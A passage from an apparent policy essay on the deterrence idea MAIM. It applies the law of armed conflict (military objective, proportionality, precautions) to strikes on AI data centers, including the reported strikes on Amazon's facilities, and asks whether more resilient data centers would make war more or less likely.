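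This is a serious obstacle for MAIM, because a campus that trains a commercial model may have no military user. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that future military use counts only if the attacker has reliable evidence of it, so the mere possibility of converting an object to military use is not enough. The advantage must also be military, which rules out the hope of pressuring an enemy to negotiate. A strike meant only to signal displeasure with a rival's AI program would therefore fail the test.

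Lawyers apply the test object by object. If one of a campus's ten separate halls runs military software and the other nine serve civilians, the military hall may be a lawful target while the others remain civilian. A substation that supplies all ten also contributes to the military work, and the law does not require that most of its output go to the military. But disabling it would stop all ten halls, so damage that an engineer considers limited can affect many more civilians than destroying a single building would.

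Under the rule of proportionality, even a strike on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker also has to take all feasible precautions, including checking what the target is and considering whether another course of action would achieve the same advantage with less risk to civilians.

States disagree about how to count the civilian side of a shared facility. The United States and Israel treat the whole facility as military, so servers that hold only civilian data do not count separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks they should. According to *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, the military manuals of Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark also leave out the harm to civilians from losing the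 use of the target itself. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, another article from the institute, warns that applying this approach to energy infrastructure could permit extensive harm to civilians.

Both camps count foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, according to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes. If a power cut would stop hospital care or water treatment, the attacker has to consider the people who would die or fall ill. Inconvenience does not count, so a few days without a banking app would matter only if people went hungry as a result. It is unsettled whether the loss of a digital service can count as harm in itself.

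An attacker often cannot know which services a data center supports. According to DIESL, the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, which few military planners would have thought to check for. Planners still have a duty to consider the effects they could reasonably foresee.

If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, an attacker gains little by disabling one data center, so less civilian harm is permissible. The same reasoning should apply to a campus that can recover within days, although a short outage would also harm fewer civilians.

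Just Security reaches no final judgment on the strikes on Amazon's data centers because it is not publicly known whether any military used them. If no military used them or was about to, the attacks were unlawful. Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian. Iranian state television said one aim was to find out what role the sites played in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that before it strikes.

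Russia and Ukraine are both parties to a treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Each site they attack therefore has to qualify as a military objective in its own right, even if the attack is a response in kind, as Ukraine describes its own attacks.

Defenders also have a duty to do what is feasible to protect civilians from attacks, for example by keeping military data out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) add in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites, so that an attack would not endanger a city. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of new American facilities are already planned for rural areas, mostly because energy is cheaper there. However, a remote campus may have fewer neighboring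 substations to help it recover.

### Whether resilience makes war less likely

Greater resilience reduces what a rival can gain by attacking. A frightened government might see a strike that would delay a project by 29 months as a last chance to avoid defeat, but it has much less reason to risk a war for a two-month delay. Leaders who receive an ambiguous warning about a rival's progress can also wait for better information.

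Repairable damage also benefits the owner, because a government that expects to recover quickly is under less pressure to attack first or retaliate immediately. Even if the damage were permanent, attacking first would be less useful than it might be in a nuclear war, because disabling a data center does not destroy the missiles the other side could fire in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that protecting data centers could instead provoke an attack, because a rival might see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance and strike before the protection was ready. They compare it to missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because each relied on being able to hit the other.

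Resilience could also push a rival toward larger attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation." A rival that could no longer cause a long outage with limited damage would have to either accept the project or threaten a much more destructive attack.

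The comparison with missile defense fits a buried campus better than it fits a spare transformer in storage. A buried campus takes years to build and is hard to explain except as preparation for an attack. A spare transformer is also useful after ordinary accidents, so rivals would have less reason to be alarmed by it and little hope of persuading its owner to give it up.

For any version of MAIM that relies on long repairs, the strongest physical threat is an outage of two years or more. Such an outage is possible largely because large transformers are scarce and owners have not bought enough spares. Owners could remove much of that threat within a few years by buying spares as an ordinary commercial precaution, without any government deciding to weaken deterrence.

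Policy advice therefore depends on whether one wants MAIM to work. Delaney notes that its supporters should favor remote sites and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it without using force. People who would rather the United States race ahead should favor hardened sites, training spread over many locations and a promise of severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to support research on verification. If governments could reliably check each other's AI projects, they could agree to pause a project by switching off its chips, which would take effect faster than sabotage and leave nothing to repair.
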